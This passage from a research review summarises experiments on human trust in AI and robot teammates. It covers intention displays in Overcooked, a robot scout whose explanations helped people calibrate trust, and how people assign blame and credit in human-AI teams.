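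In two other experiments, higher trust went with better results. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), which had 119 participants, the agent with the highest team scores also got higher trust ratings than one of the two agents it was compared with. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people who won a game with an AI teammate gave it an average trust rating of 3.36, compared with 2.44 from those who lost or drew. That study covered only 21 games, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

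An AI's record can also be a poor guide to how much it will help. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) had 52 people play six slot machines with unknown odds. On each of 30 turns, people chose a machine, saw which one an AI would pick, and then made a final choice. Only the person played and earned a bonus, so the AI was closer to an adviser than to a partner sharing the reward. The researchers measured how many points each player lost compared with always playing the best machine.

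Playing alone, the best AI lost 22 points, the second-best AI lost 23, and people lost 23 on average. But people did about 6 points better with the best AI's suggestions than with the second-best AI's. A much weaker AI, which lost 36 points alone, helped people about as much as the second-best AI did. Pandya and colleagues call the 6-point gap significant, but the only pairwise test they describe compares the best AI with the worst of the four.

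People changed their choice to match the AI's suggestion only about 4% of the time. But the suggestions seem to have had a delayed effect. Without help, people took 5.4 turns on average to choose a machine that the best AI would have suggested. When they could see its suggestions, they took fewer than 2. Many experiments on advice count only immediate switches, so they could miss much of an AI's influence.

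In Pandya and colleagues' figures, people's ratings match how much each AI helped them more closely than how well it played alone, although Pandya and colleagues say the ratings followed how well the AIs played alone. The AIs that lost 23 and 36 points alone both got a trust rating of 4.2, and people did about equally well with each.

### Partners that show what they intend to do

Some researchers have tested communication by having an AI display its intentions. This shows people what the AI will do next but not why, so it is not quite an explanation. In a cooking game, for example, a player who sees that the AI is going to get onions can keep out of its way, but can't tell from that whether the soup needs them.

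In *Trusting Artificial Agents*, Le Guillou, Prévot and Berberian (2023) used a version of the video game Overcooked in which a person and an AI share a kitchen and make as many soups as they can in 50 seconds. Sixty people played 50 rounds each. Half could see the AI's intentions, and the other half saw only its movements. A bad round lowered the pair's score, but everyone received the same payment.

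People who could see the AI's intentions trusted it more and thought it contributed more to the team. They also pressed fewer keys, but their teams scored no better.

Le Guillou and colleagues treat the higher rating of the AI's contribution as a sign that people gave the AI more control. This evidence is indirect because no one had to decide whether to hand over a task, and the display changed people's impression of the AI's contribution more than it changed the actual contribution.

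The paper's subtitle, "Communication Trumps Performance", also overstates what the experiment showed. Both groups played with the same AI, so the researchers could not compare the effect of communication with that of a better or worse partner. They showed only that trust can rise without any improvement in results. The extra trust may even have been misplaced, because teams tended to score higher when the AI contributed less.

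A larger experiment found less benefit. In *Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025), 279 people each walked a character to one of four workstations while an AI inferred their destination from their movements and fetched the right tool. Pairs did better if they took fewer steps. Some people had a display of the stations the AI still considered possible, either all the time or at the press of a button. The display did not significantly change the number of steps or how satisfied people were. Its benefits appeared only in written comments, where people without it often described the AI's behaviour as confusing.

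How much a language-model partner communicates may also affect how people judge it. In *From Assumptions to Actions* (2026), 12 people did simulated household tasks with such an agent. In interviews, they said an agent that never sent messages was harder to trust because its intentions were unclear, while one that sent a message before every action disrupted their work.

### A robot with a faulty camera

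None of these communication experiments varied how good the partner was, and the effort game and Hanabi included no explanations. Wang, Pynadath and Hill varied both the robot's ability and its explanations in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (2016). They analysed data from 140 people who searched a simulated town with a robot scout, in three missions of eight buildings each.

The robot scanned each building and reported whether it was safe. The person then decided whether to wear protective gear, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. Entering a dangerous building without it was fatal, and the team had to restart the town. Everyone earned a flat $10, so failure took up participants' time but didn't reduce their pay.

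Some people worked with a robot that was always right, while others worked with one that had a faulty camera and sometimes reported that a building was safe when there were gunmen inside. People found out whether the robot was right when they entered the building. Some robots gave only a verdict, some added how confident they were, and some listed what each sensor had detected.

| | Trust in the reliable robot (1 to 7) | Trust in the faulty robot (1 to 7) | Followed the reliable robot | Followed the faulty robot |
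|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 6.39 | 4.31 | 93.4% | 74.2% |
| Verdict and confidence | 6.18 | 6.15 | 87.8% | 84.6% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 6.57 | 6.07 | 93.0% | 81.5% |

This appears to support the either-or view. The robot's reliability changed how often people followed it by 19 percentage points when it gave only a verdict, by only 3 points when it added its confidence, and by about 12 when it listed its readings. Explanations significantly changed the effect of reliability on both trust and how often people followed the robot. By contrast, Jones and colleagues found no sign that an adviser's record mattered less when the adviser argued for its answers.

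But the robot's explanations also helped people spot its mistakes, which the arguments in that experiment mostly failed to do. When the camera missed a gunman, the microphone might still pick up hostile talk. The sensor readings then conflicted, and the robot's confidence fell. Because the faulty robot was wrong about one time in six, we can use the paper's averages to estimate how often people followed its right and wrong advice.

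| Faulty robot | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Missions that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 78% | 57% | 52% |
| Verdict and confidence | 96% | 28% | 97% |
| Verdict and sensor readings | 91% | 34% | 94% |

The estimates are rough because teams that had to start again searched some buildings twice. They suggest that explanations led people to accept more of the robot's right advice and less of its wrong advice. If so, the explanations did more than persuade, as did the routes highlighted in the mazes. Much of this change does not show in the overall rate at which people followed the robot's advice, because the two effects partly offset each other. On that measure, the groups with the faulty robot did not differ significantly.

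The results don't show whether people stopped relying on the robot's track record. People whose faulty robot gave explanations completed nearly all their missions, so they may have trusted it because they had repeatedly seen the team succeed. Wang and colleagues similarly suggest that explanations increased trust in the faulty robot by making it more useful.

People who saw only a confidence figure also felt they understood how the faulty robot made decisions. They rated their understanding at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 among those who saw only verdicts. But they could not have learned from the figure how the robot worked or that its camera was broken.

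Some errors also had worse consequences than others. If the robot is 67% confident that a building is safe, there is a one-in-three chance of danger, so gear that takes a minute is worth wearing if starting again would take more than three minutes. The paper still counts wearing it as a wrong decision if the building turns out to be safe.

*My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (Gurney, Pynadath and Wang, 2023) later used data from these missions and from a similar experiment with 45 buildings. It found that people's opinion of the robot also depended on how well they themselves had done. The robot's advice followed a fixed script, so people working with the same version got different results only because they made different choices. Those who chose better thought the robot was more benevolent. In the original missions, four more correct decisions out of 24 went with a benevolence rating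 about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. The results for the robot's ability and integrity were weaker or less consistent.

Gurney and colleagues suggest that people's feelings about the outcome affect how they judge the robot. If so, people judge a partner's record partly by their own successes and failures. Alternatively, people who paid more attention to the robot may have both chosen better and liked it more.

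The reconnaissance missions are the only experiment found that varied both a partner's track record and its explanations in a task with a shared outcome. They did not vary the consequences of failure. No replication with a language-model partner was found, though one may exist. The trivia tournament run by Gor and colleagues included track records, explanations and a shared score, but no one assigned the records or explanations at random.

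### Who gets the blame and the credit

When a team fails and it isn't clear why, people hold a human more responsible if the teammate was an AI. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with about 1,800 people in total. Participants read about a bank's two-member lending team that had made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. An audit found the team at fault but didn't identify which member was responsible. Participants divided responsibility between the two members on a scale from 0 to 100.

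Participants assigned a person 7 to 14 points more responsibility when the person's teammate was an AI than when it was a human colleague. They did the same when they imagined themselves as that person. In one of the studies, they took 59 points of responsibility alongside an AI and 48 alongside a colleague. This seems to be partly because they thought the AI had less freedom to choose its actions. But the scenarios were imagined, and no one stood to lose anything.

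People who really share gains and losses with another human are less generous. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (Okada, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes data from 764 people who searched for food in pairs. Going further brought bigger rewards but a higher risk of attack by a predator. Each person chose how far to go, the pair went to the midpoint of the two choices, and they split the gains and losses equally. Both could see the other's choice before dividing the credit or blame.

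On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed on average 0.08 more of the credit for gains than of the blame for losses. Those who had chosen the riskier option accepted more of the blame, so people took some account of what each had done. Okada and colleagues gave the same task to pairs of language-model agents, which showed a smaller bias of 0.03. The researchers did not pair people with AIs, so it isn't known whether people would claim credit and avoid blame similarly with an AI partner.

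One experiment with real contributions hints that people might not blame an AI partner much. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people paid into a common pot with teammates, including one that the researchers described as an AI. Most participants said the AI had helped the group and that they wouldn't blame it for failures. They also saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, so they may have thought blame didn't apply to it. Participants who trusted the AI more also contributed more.

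People can also blame a human expert who works with an AI. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) asked 166 people to imagine they were patients and watch a video of a technician scanning a leg for a blood clot. In some versions, the technician made two mistakes and corrected them with the help of an AI or a reference book. The final scan was always successful, so the mistakes caused the imagined patient no lasting harm.

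The researchers combined these results with data from 157 people in an earlier study of academic advisers. The expert's mistakes lowered all eight ratings of the expert, including trust and willingness to use the expert again. The mistakes had no measurable effect on trust in the AI, or in the expert and the AI as a team.

This is limited evidence of a difference. Kim and colleagues did not test whether trust in the expert fell significantly more than trust in the AI. The AI also never made a mistake, so people had no reason to trust it less, and could reasonably have trusted it more for catching the expert's errors. The experiment doesn't show what happens when the AI makes the mistake and the human catches it.

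None of these studies measured whether people refuse an AI's advice because they expect to be blamed for a joint failure.
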